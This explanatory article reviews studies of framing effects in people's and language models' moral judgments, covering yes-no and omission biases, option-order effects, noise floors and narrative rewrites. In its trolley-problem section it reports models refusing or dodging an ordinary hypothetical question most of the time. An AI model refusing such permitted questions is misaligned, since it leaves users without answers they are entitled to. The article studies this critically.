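# Framing effects in language models' moral judgments, and what debiasing them should preserve

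## What is a framing effect in a moral judgment, and how is it measured in a language model?

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how a question is presented, when nothing relevant to the right answer has changed. Psychologists have studied these effects in people since the early 1980s. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also show them, and many people now ask these systems for advice on everyday moral and personal conflicts. A model's verdict is its answer to a moral case, such as "do it" or "the narrator is at fault".

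Suppose a friend tells you that she has lost part of the savings she shares with her partner, and asks you not to tell him. You ask a model to choose between two options, keeping her secret or telling her partner, and it answers "keep her secret". If it answers "tell him" when the same options are listed in reverse order, the change is a framing effect, because the order of the options should not affect the verdict.

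We can also keep the order fixed and change the sum she lost from $200 to $20,000. The size of the loss is a morally relevant feature, meaning a fact about the case that bears on the right verdict, because the partner has a much stronger claim to know about the larger loss. The verdict need not change, since someone could reasonably think the confidence should be kept in both versions. But a model that responds identically to both has missed that the case for telling is stronger at $20,000.

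A model shows a framing effect when it changes its verdict without a reason, and over-invariance when it keeps its verdict despite a reason to change it. Testers look for framing effects with invariance pairs, two versions of a case that differ only in something morally irrelevant. They look for over-invariance with contrast pairs, which differ in a morally relevant feature. Philosophers disagree about whether some features are relevant, but a test still needs both kinds of pair, because a model that gave the same verdict on every case would pass every invariance pair and be useless as an adviser.

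### Framing effects in people

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read that program A would save 200 people, while program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under program C, while program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. A and C have the same outcome, since saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 dead, and B and D are also equivalent. Yet 72% of the first group favored A, while only 22% of the second favored C (recounted in McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*).

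Similar changes of wording affect judgments about killing. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one set of individuals or another would die. Half the participants read a "kill" wording and half read a "save" wording of the same outcomes, and the wording strongly influenced their answers. The order of the dilemmas affected answers in a series built from a single kind of dilemma but made no major difference in two other series.

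Training in ethics does not seem to remove framing effects. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On problems modeled on the disease case, 79% of the philosophers took the gamble when they read about deaths, and 32% when they read about lives saved. The figures for the other group were 83% and 43%.

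Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway car will kill five people unless someone intervenes. The person can either divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one (Switch), or push a bystander into its path (Push). When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave the two acts the same moral rating, compared with 45% when it came second. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not shrink the effects of wording or order. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems.

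Horvath and Wiegmann later found a partial exception in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They tested five framing effects, and the disease-type wording still affected moral philosophers. But changing "the five swimmers being saved" to "the fisherman being killed" had a significant effect only on laypeople. Across all five scenarios, the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups, so this is weak evidence that expertise protects against framing.

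A framing effect can be statistically significant and still leave most judgments unchanged. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, estimates how many. If 90% of one group call an act right under one frame and 20% of another group call it right under a second frame, she reasons, then 70% of people would have answered differently under the other frame. This method gave an average of 80% of judgments unchanged across published experiments with significant effects, with individual results between 60% and 96%. Demaree-Cotton suggests that this may be reliable enough for people to trust such judgments provisionally.

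McDonald and colleagues correctly object that a difference between groups doesn't measure the chance that a given person's judgment depends on the frame. Most of these experiments show each person only one frame, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 90% answer "right" under one frame and 20% under the other, the share who would change could be 70%, if everyone who changes moves from "right" to "wrong". It could also be as high as 90%, if 80% move that way and 10% move the other. The 80% average is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of judgments that stay the same in the comparisons it covers, although Demaree-Cotton also left out comparisons that showed no significant effect, and including them would raise the average. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers cannot estimate the extent of the problem accurately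 unless they also show both frames to the same people.

The meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues is a better guide to the average strength of the effect. They pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared a positive wording such as "lives saved" with a negative one such as "lives lost". In experiments that showed each person only one frame, the two groups differed by 0.50 standard deviations, conventionally a moderate effect. But small studies with weak results appeared to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22.

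People also change their verdicts when the framing stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, with only the characters' names altered. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the scale's midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Participants who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. A framing study that ignored these changes would count some of them as effects of the wording, and studies of language models risk the same mistake.

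### Getting a verdict out of a model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It starts from a text to continue, called the prompt, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A researcher writes a prompt containing the case and a question, then determines the verdict from the model's reply.

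Replies are easiest to read and count when the prompt lists the permitted answers, a format called forced choice. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to judge 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models had to assign fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. However, the format can influence the answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) notes that a yes-or-no question ties each verdict to one word in one position, so a single answer cannot show whether the verdict, the word or the position produced it.

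When a model answers in free text, listed options can't influence its answer, but a person or another model has to classify the reply. Huang had models state a decision between two courses of action in their own words, and a second model then transcribed the decision. Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the transcriptions that both scored. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the post, with no instruction to judge, and got looser advice. When human annotators sorted 100 of these replies into the five categories, their agreement was only 66.1%, though it was 88.7% on the simpler question of whether the narrator was to blame. Much of the gap between the two studies is probably due to the task, since a stated decision between two courses of action is easier to classify than a paragraph of sympathy and suggestions. The two judge models could also agree because they make the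 same mistakes.

Researchers can also ask for a rating. The models in Huang's study rated how acceptable each course of action was on scales of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, which shows how strongly a model leans as well as in which direction. If a developer gives access to the scores for the next token, researchers can calculate the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated samples. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) checked this method against 50 repeated samples at each of three settings, and the results agreed well.

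Those settings were values of the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the draw. If answer $i$ has score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If a model scores "keep her secret" one point higher than "tell him", and each answer is treated as a single token, it answers "keep her secret" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 92% of the time at 0.4. As the temperature approaches 0, that share approaches 100%. Two runs of the same prompt on the same model would give different answers 39% of the time at temperature 1 and 14% of the time at 0.4.

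No temperature setting is obviously correct. Low temperatures give repeatable answers, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that the most repeatable setting may be the least representative of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Huang used a temperature of 1, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 0.4. Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), because of rounding differences in the computation and unannounced updates by developers.

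The evidence on how much temperature matters can look contradictory because tests measure two different quantities, how often a single verdict repeats and how much an overall rate varies between batches of runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which concerns models that grade other models' work, cites tests in which the same verdict came back more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a simulated insider-trading scenario in which the rate of violations varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between identical batches of 300 runs, and lowering the temperature did not reduce the variation. Some of this variation is ordinary sampling error, since a rate near 50% estimated from 300 runs has a standard deviation of about 3 points.

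### Flip rate and noise floor

To test for a framing effect, a researcher gives a model the original case and the edited case in separate conversations and compares the verdicts. This is easier with models than with people, because a person who sees both versions of the disease problem may notice that they describe the same choice. Huang ran each trial as a new request, with no memory carried over from the others, so the same model could judge both versions without one answer influencing the next.

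The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes after the edit. The noise floor is the share in which it changes when the identical prompt runs again. Suppose that in 100 cases like the one about the savings, swapping the order of the options changes 10 verdicts, a flip rate of 10%, and rerunning the original prompts changes 8. About 8 verdicts would then have changed even if the swap had no effect, so the evidence for a framing effect is only the remaining 2 cases in 100. With so few cases, the uncertainty on that difference is around 4 points, so it could easily be zero. With 10,000 cases, the same 2-point difference would be hard to explain by chance, though the effect would still look small.

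The floor depends on how a study computes it. van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran every original post three times and counted a post as unstable unless all three verdicts agreed. This gave a floor of 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, averaging 8.3%. Trivial edits to the posts flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which they describe as largely within the noise. That description is a little generous, because when three runs split two against one, only two of the three possible pairs disagree, so 8.3% on their measure corresponds to roughly 5.5% for a single rerun. For GPT-4.1, the trivial edits flipped 7.3% of verdicts, well above its floor by either measure.

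Subtracting the floor can also hide a real effect. Imagine a case so finely balanced that a model answers "tell him" half the time, and an edit that raises this to 80%. Two runs of the original disagree half the time. One run of the original and one of the edited version also disagree half the time ($0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8$). The difference is zero, although the edit moved the answer by 30 points. Rerunning both versions solves this. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of "tell him" before and after the edit, the flip rate minus the average of the two rerun rates is

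$$\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2,$$

which is zero only if the edit made no difference. In the example it is $0.50 - 0.41 = 0.09$, the square of 0.3.

The direction of the changes also helps distinguish a framing effect from noise. When the prompt is identical, a change from "keep" to "tell" is exactly as likely as the reverse. If 9 of the 10 changes in the savings example went towards telling, that would be decent evidence of a framing effect, even if the total was barely above the noise floor. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time.

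Setting the temperature to 0 pushes the floor close to zero, so flips can largely be attributed to the edit, but the flip rate still doesn't measure how much the edit changed the model's probabilities. An edit that moves the probability of an answer from 51% to 49% counts as one flip, the same as an edit that moves it from 99% to 1%.

Contrast pairs, where the tester hopes to see a change, also need a noise floor. If 10 verdicts change when the loss rises from $200 to $20,000 in 100 such cases, but 8 would have changed on a rerun anyway, the hundredfold increase in the stakes has had little effect on the verdicts. The model may still have responded in a way that isn't visible in them. At temperature 0, the probability of "tell him" could rise from 5% to 40% and the model would still answer "keep her secret" every time. Ratings, answer probabilities or repeated sampling at a higher temperature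 would reveal that change.

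## How much do answer format, option order and yes-or-no wording move a model's verdict?

Changing the form of a question can alter almost none of a model's verdicts or nearly all of them, depending on the model. In 2026 Huang put the same 18 dilemmas to ten models in many forms. In one set of questions, half asked whether the model approved of an act and half asked whether it opposed the same act. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to more than 95% of them, while Gemini 3 Flash showed hardly any such bias. Earlier studies also found large effects, but they could not show whether a new wording had changed the model's moral judgment or only the way it filled in the answer.

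### Labels and the order of options

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave several models dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", in which different people or animals died, and asked which was better. Takemoto concluded that the models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

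Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, and got nearly identical results. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 chose "(B)" in almost all of its valid answers, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

Oh and Demberg found that the way Takemoto's code generated scenarios could make a model that always picked the same label appear to have preferences. Choosing Case 1 saved the larger group about 75% of the time in scenarios about group size, and saved the pets about 75% of the time in scenarios about species. A model that chose Case 1 without reading either description would therefore have seemed to care about numbers and to prefer pets to people.

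Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of scenarios and counted how often four open models changed their choice after an edit that left both outcomes intact:

| Edit to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the two labels | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Swap the two descriptions | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Use "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
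| Turn the final instruction into a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| Add a double bar as a separator | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

These figures include some choices that would have changed on a rerun of the same prompt, because Oh and Demberg used a temperature of 0.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate of such random changes can't be much above 11%, because changing the separator changed only 11% of its choices. Swapping the labels changed 37%, so most of those changes must be an effect of the labels. The same reasoning applies to Mistral, which changed 9% of its choices after one edit and 78% after another.

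Oh and Demberg say that previous conclusions about the moral judgments of language models "cannot be upheld". This is clearly right for Llama 2, whose apparent values came largely from a tendency to pick one label. It is less clear for the larger models. On the balanced scenarios, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still showed consistent preferences on several dimensions, although these differed substantially from the ones Takemoto reported. All of these models are now old and weak, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest. Unbalanced scenarios could still distort a test of any model, because they make a preference for a label look like a moral preference.

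### Omission bias and yes-no bias

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), the best-known study of question wording, compared models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 cases. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Thirteen of the cases were moral dilemmas that set the benefits of an act against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought.

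The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

An omission bias is a preference for not acting that persists when a case is reworded so that not acting leads to the opposite outcome. Endorsing inaction in only one version could simply reflect a view about that case. Suppose a woman hates her job, but it helps many people. The altruistic choice is to stay, which requires no action. If she instead has an offer of such a job, the altruistic choice is to accept it, which requires her to act. Someone who cares only about the outcome should favor the altruistic choice in both cases or in neither.

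404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required action or meant leaving things as they were. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were. That gap of nearly 50 points is far larger than any the human participants showed, though some philosophers would defend a preference for omission.

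In a second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues also reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" changed places. 404 Media gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version asks "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and the other "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Answering "no" to both is a contradiction. Most of the models showed a yes-no bias, leaning towards "no" whichever course of action it stood for, so their advice could reverse with the question. People showed no such bias. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, named GPT-4o as an exception among the models.

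A third study, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from r/AmItheAsshole. 404 Media reports an average yes-no difference of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. According to its description, the paired questions asked whether the narrator was wrong to do something and whether the narrator was wrong not to do it. If so, answering "no" to both is coherent, because many everyday choices are acceptable either way. This can't easily explain the whole gap between people and models, since people answered the same questions, but the models may have been more lenient.

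People also respond to wording, despite the small human figure. Huang puts the average effect of reframing on people at about 12 percentage points, using Cheung and colleagues' published data. These shifts did not favor "no", so they could largely cancel out when averaged.

The last study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only been pretrained, meaning it had learned to predict text. The second, Meta's chatbot, had then been fine-tuned, or trained further, to be a helpful assistant. The third, Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases and the other two did not.

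Including Centaur in the comparison suggests that the biases come from chatbot training rather than from fine-tuning in general. Maier told Dolan that the attempt to instill good behavior had "induced the biases documented in our paper". That is plausible for Llama 3.1, but the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't identify which part of the chatbot training was responsible. Developers also use different data and methods, so there is little reason to expect the same biases in every chatbot.

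### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

In the earlier example, a friend has lost part of the savings she shares with her partner. A model answers "no" to the prompt "Do you approve of telling her partner? Answer only with yes or no". Repeating the prompt won't show whether that answer comes from a verdict against telling her partner, a bias toward the word "no" or a bias toward the last option, because each would produce the same answer.

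Huang separates the effects of these features with a crossed design, which tests every combination of them. Nineteen of the 20 dilemmas come word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The main analysis leaves out two dilemmas about a veterinarian, which several models refused to answer.

The first step is to ask both "Do you approve of this act?" and "Do you oppose this act?", so that the same verdict requires opposite words. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model supports the act when support takes a "yes", as in the first question. Let $p_-$ be the probability that it supports the act when support takes a "no", as in the second. Then

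$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

The stance $z$ runs from −1 (the model always rejects the act) to +1 (it always supports the act). The bias $b$ runs from −1 (the model always answers "no") to +1 (it always answers "yes").

Suppose the model supports telling the partner in 30% of its answers to the "approve" question and 80% of its answers to the "oppose" question. Its stance is $0.3 + 0.8 - 1 = 0.1$, a slight lean towards telling him, and its bias is $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$, a strong tendency to answer "no". A researcher would conclude that the model usually favours keeping the secret if they asked only the first question, and telling him if they asked only the second.

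The second step is to repeat both questions with "Answer only with no or yes". Suppose the two figures are now 45% and 65%, so that the bias is −0.2. A pull towards the word "no" acts in the same direction in both orders, while a pull towards the last option changes direction. We can therefore separate them by taking half the sum and half the difference:

$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{-0.5 + (-0.2)}{2} = -0.35, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{-0.5 - (-0.2)}{2} = -0.15.$$

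The two components add up to the original bias of −0.5.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off and the options in the usual order, the bias is −0.91. Huang's method splits this into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. Printing "no" first would therefore still leave a bias of −0.49. Randomizing the order, a common precaution in surveys, would cancel only the position part, which is less than a quarter of the bias. The exact figures deserve some caution because Sonnet 4.5 gave a full set of usable answers in only 43% of the planned groups of matched questions.

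Even in this design, the word "no" still expresses the negative verdict, so the third step replaces the words with arbitrary labels, as in "Answer only with a single letter: A for yes or B for no". Huang swaps which letter means "yes", which option comes first and whether the question uses "approve" or "oppose", making eight versions. If a model favors the affirmative verdict whichever letter stands for it, the cause can't be a preference for a word, a letter or a position.

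An earlier version of Huang's paper, which covered fewer models, found almost no pull of this kind in any leading model. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model that Huang added later, is an exception. It has almost no bias when the answers are "yes" and "no", so it would pass a test that only changed "approve" to "oppose". But when it answers with letters and no reasoning, it has a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, meaning it gave that verdict about 71% of the time, even though the affirmative stood for opposite views in the two halves of the test.

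A yes-or-no question measures bias towards a word and bias towards a verdict together. Luna could therefore pass the simpler test despite a bias towards the affirmative verdict, if an equally strong bias towards the word "no" cancelled it out. Alternatively, the bias towards the affirmative verdict may arise only when Luna has to translate its answer into a letter. The results don't settle which explanation is right.

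Luna's pull appeared in all 15 tests that Huang ran with different labels and amounts of reasoning, at strengths from +0.16 to +0.42, so it was not specific to the letters A and B. It did depend on the verbs, though. When Huang used pairs of complete questions about opposite courses of action, in the style of Cheung and colleagues, the pull shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. It would therefore be a mistake to describe Luna as generally inclined to agree.

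A reasonable objection to the approve-or-oppose method is that someone who is neutral about an act neither approves of it nor opposes it, and can honestly answer "no" to both questions. Huang accepts that forced answers can't fully rule out neutrality, but has good evidence that it doesn't explain most of the effect. When the models could answer in their own words, 97.5% of their replies committed to a course of action. The pull towards "no" also collapsed when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", a change that should not affect a neutral respondent. GPT-5.4 mini, like Sonnet 4.5, was close to undecided on almost all the dilemmas, yet it had almost no pull towards "no".

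### Why close cases move most

A model that is sure of its verdict has little room for bias. If $z$ is 0.8, $b$ cannot be larger than 0.2 in either direction. Huang describes the relationship with a simple model:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's view of the act, estimated from separate ratings, and runs from −1 to +1. The wording shifts this view by $m$, and $s$ determines how sharply the answer switches from one side to the other as the view changes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, Huang estimates $m = -0.11$ and $s = 0.20$ for the pull towards the word "no". These values give a bias of −0.27 when the model is exactly undecided, but only −0.05 when its view is +0.6.

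The average bias in a study therefore depends on which dilemmas the researcher chose. The same susceptible model can look robust on easy cases and will look erratic on close ones. This matters for comparing studies and for anyone using a model as an adviser, since people mostly ask for advice about cases they find difficult.

Reasoning before answering often reduces the bias, but not always. A reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens shrank Sonnet 4.5's bias by 0.70, and maximum effort shrank Claude Opus 5's by 0.28. In GPT-5.4 mini, a low level of reasoning moved answers 0.17 towards "yes" and made the model more biased. Sonnet 4.6's bias hardly changed at its low reasoning setting, where it used no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

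Huang tested 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and 20 had at least one bias that remained clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high effort. Only a few models had very large biases.

### Ratings and free-text answers

The ratings behind $\theta$ are much steadier than the yes-or-no answers. Huang had models rate each act using 24 versions of the question. The versions varied the scale, which end of it was favorable, and whether they asked if the act was acceptable, if it was right or if one should do it. Half asked about the alternative action instead. Across the versions, a model's view of a dilemma typically had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21. Its views of different dilemmas had a range of 1.35 to 1.98, out of a maximum of 2, so the form of the question rarely obscured the difference between an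 act the model favored and one it rejected.

These figures are not directly comparable to the bias of −0.91 because they measure different things. A standard deviation of 0.21 means that two randomly chosen forms would typically differ by about 0.3. That is still far smaller than Sonnet 4.5's bias, but comparable to the biases of several other models.

The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" accounted for 45% of the remaining variation, the largest share, while the choice of scale accounted for only 2% to 3%. Some of the variation may be reasonable, because these words have different meanings. For example, an act can be acceptable without being what someone should do.

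In a typical configuration, about 10% of the variation in ratings came from repeating the same question and 90% from changing its form. A test that only repeated the same question would therefore make these models look very reliable. In the earlier version of the paper, repeated replies to a single yes-or-no question were also mostly unanimous, yet between 15% and 50% of the dilemmas had at least two equivalent forms that produced opposite majority verdicts.

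Free-text answers support the idea that the models have fairly stable views. In the earlier version, most models' free-text decisions correlated with their ratings at between 0.82 and 0.90. Bias also stayed low when models chose directly between two described courses of action, averaging below 0.1 in every model. So the bias comes more from requiring a "yes" or "no" than from requiring a choice.

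Huang calls this stable pattern an "internal moral scale". The evidence shows that the ratings depend mainly on the dilemma and that another way of asking gives similar results, but not that the views are good. Gemini 3 Flash was among the models least affected by format, but on several dilemmas about harming some people to help others, its ratings were the reverse of the other models' ratings. On one of these, it rated the sacrifice at +0.99, while the leading models averaged −0.67. Its written explanations argued for the sacrifice, so this looks like a real moral disagreement.

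High reasoning effort also moved the ratings of GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.4 mini by about 0.19 towards accepting such sacrifices, but hardly changed those of the Claude models. Reasoning can therefore change a model's judgment as well as reduce its bias, and someone comparing only yes-or-no answers could easily confuse the two effects.

### How far this revises the 2025 reading

Cheung and colleagues described models that flip their decision when the question changes. Huang's results suggest that newer models, at least, often keep the same underlying view when their answer flips. If so, the yes-no bias is not a general tendency to reject things. The bias also varies between models from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very strongly biased towards "no", while its successor, Sonnet 5, was slightly biased towards "yes".

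This revision is important but limited, because Huang tested none of the models in the 2025 study, so we don't know what produced the biases in GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. In one check, Huang asked Sonnet 4.6 the original questions from Cheung and colleagues and found a bias of only −0.12. Balancing the order of the options brought this to +0.01, but the uncertainty ranged from −0.12 to +0.16, so a modest bias towards either word is still possible.

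Huang's results don't overturn the finding that the 2025 models have an omission bias. The study kept the text of each dilemma fixed and changed only the question, so it can't show whether models still prefer inaction when a case is rewritten to reverse its consequences.

The yes-no bias still matters to users. Someone who asks a chatbot "Should I stay?" gets a yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't help them that the model would give consistent ratings if asked for them. But the bias may be easier to avoid than the 2025 study implied, because asking the model to choose between staying and leaving would remove most of it.

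### Refusals and the trolley problem

The studies so far mainly examined which answer a model gave, but wording can also determine whether it answers at all. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared two OpenAI models on the trolley problem and its footbridge version, in which saving five people requires pushing someone to their death. The model that reasons before answering, o1-mini, gave more utilitarian answers (sacrificing one person to save five) than GPT-4o, which does not.

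Their prompt did not describe the case. It began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test on four models and then tried three variations. One reversed the order to "No or Yes", one replaced the opening sentence with a full description of the case, and one asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The table gives the share of "yes" answers out of 100 requests for each version:

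| Case and model | Original | Order reversed | Case described | "Is it permissible?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
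| Footbridge, o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

On the original trolley prompt, GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time. In the other 69% of replies, it refused or gave no clear answer. Counting only the "yes" answers would therefore have made GPT-4o seem morally opposed to pulling the lever, when it mostly failed to give a verdict. Once it gave clear verdicts, it agreed with the reasoning models.

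These refusals seem to have required both the request for advice and the missing description. Himmelreich attributes them to the "Should I" wording, arguing that a request for advice triggers the model's safety training. But the wording can't fully explain them, because the version with a full description changed only the opening sentence and kept "Should I", and GPT-4o answered "yes" to it every time.

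On the footbridge dilemma, the two reasoning models often refused to answer the original prompt, o3-mini 86% of the time and o3 55%. Reversing the options cut o3's refusals to 28% and raised its "no" answers from 40% to 66%, while its "yes" answers barely changed. When the prompt described the case, both models endorsed pushing far more often than GPT-4o, which never did. The original claim that reasoning models are more utilitarian therefore has some support, but only on this dilemma and only under some wordings.

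GPT-4o-mini's approval of pushing in the footbridge case rose from 7% to 92% when the question changed from what the user should do to what is permissible. These questions are not equivalent, though Himmelreich treats them as if they were. Someone can consistently think that pushing is permissible and still advise against it. That probably doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's shift, since on the trolley problem it also answered "yes" when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were reversed. But a more careful model could be correct to answer the two questions differently.

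Answers also varied by date. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% of the time on March 14, with the same prompt, settings and named model version. The difference is much too large to be sampling error, and answers were stable within each session. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model. A noise floor measured in a single session would not include such a change, so a researcher who tests one wording one week and another the next could easily mistake the change for a framing effect.

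## How much does the way the story is told move a model's verdict?

Retelling a dilemma can change a model's verdict even when the events stay the same, but the best-known estimate of this effect also includes a change in the question. van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited Reddit posts in eleven ways and asked four models who was at fault. Small changes to details flipped 7.5% of verdicts, sentences written to favor or blame the narrator flipped 10.8%, and what they call point-of-view shifts flipped 24.3%. In a separate study, unrelated paragraphs about unpleasant experiences made GPT-4.1 much more likely to call everyday behavior wrong.

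### Eleven edits to the same posts

van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each of the 2,939 posts. Three of the edits were trivial: removing a background sentence, changing a detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant sentence.

Six "persuasion" edits added a sentence about blame. In three, the narrator expressed guilt, admitted behaving this way before, or reported that friends disapproved. In the other three, the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong, reported that friends approved, or said the other person always behaved badly.

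The last two edits rewrote the whole post. One kept it in the first person but removed every reference to Reddit, and the other told it in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person".

A flip was any departure from the majority verdict in three runs of the original post:

| Model | Trivial edits | Persuasion | Point of view | Noise floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
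| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

This noise floor overstates how often a single rerun changes a verdict, so the trivial edits probably had a real but small effect.

Some of the edits may also have been less trivial than intended. One removed the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict. But one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, with only one post in common.

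A flipped verdict doesn't always change the answer to the narrator's main question, whether they were in the wrong. For example, a change from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault" still clears the narrator. Overall, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, ranging from 28% for GPT-4.1 to 78% for Qwen2.5-72B. The share was 55% for point-of-view edits, so those edits changed whether the narrator was to blame in about 13% of cases.

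### How much of this is point of view?

Most of the point-of-view effect probably comes from changes to the wording and the prompt rather than the change in perspective. Posts on the forum are already in the first person, so the "first-person" edit kept the same perspective. It removed the Reddit slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The new prompt also described the text as an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "At_Fault", whereas the original described it as a post from the forum and asked for one of the forum's acronyms. Together, these changes flipped 21.3% of verdicts.

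The third-person version flipped 27.3%. The six-point gap better estimates what the third-person telling added, but it is still rough, because the labels changed again and the two edits may have flipped verdicts on different posts. A cleaner test would use the same instructions for both versions and compare the verdicts directly.

Even then, a neutral third-person summary can lose information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can change how intentional an act seems or how close the people seem, and either could matter morally.

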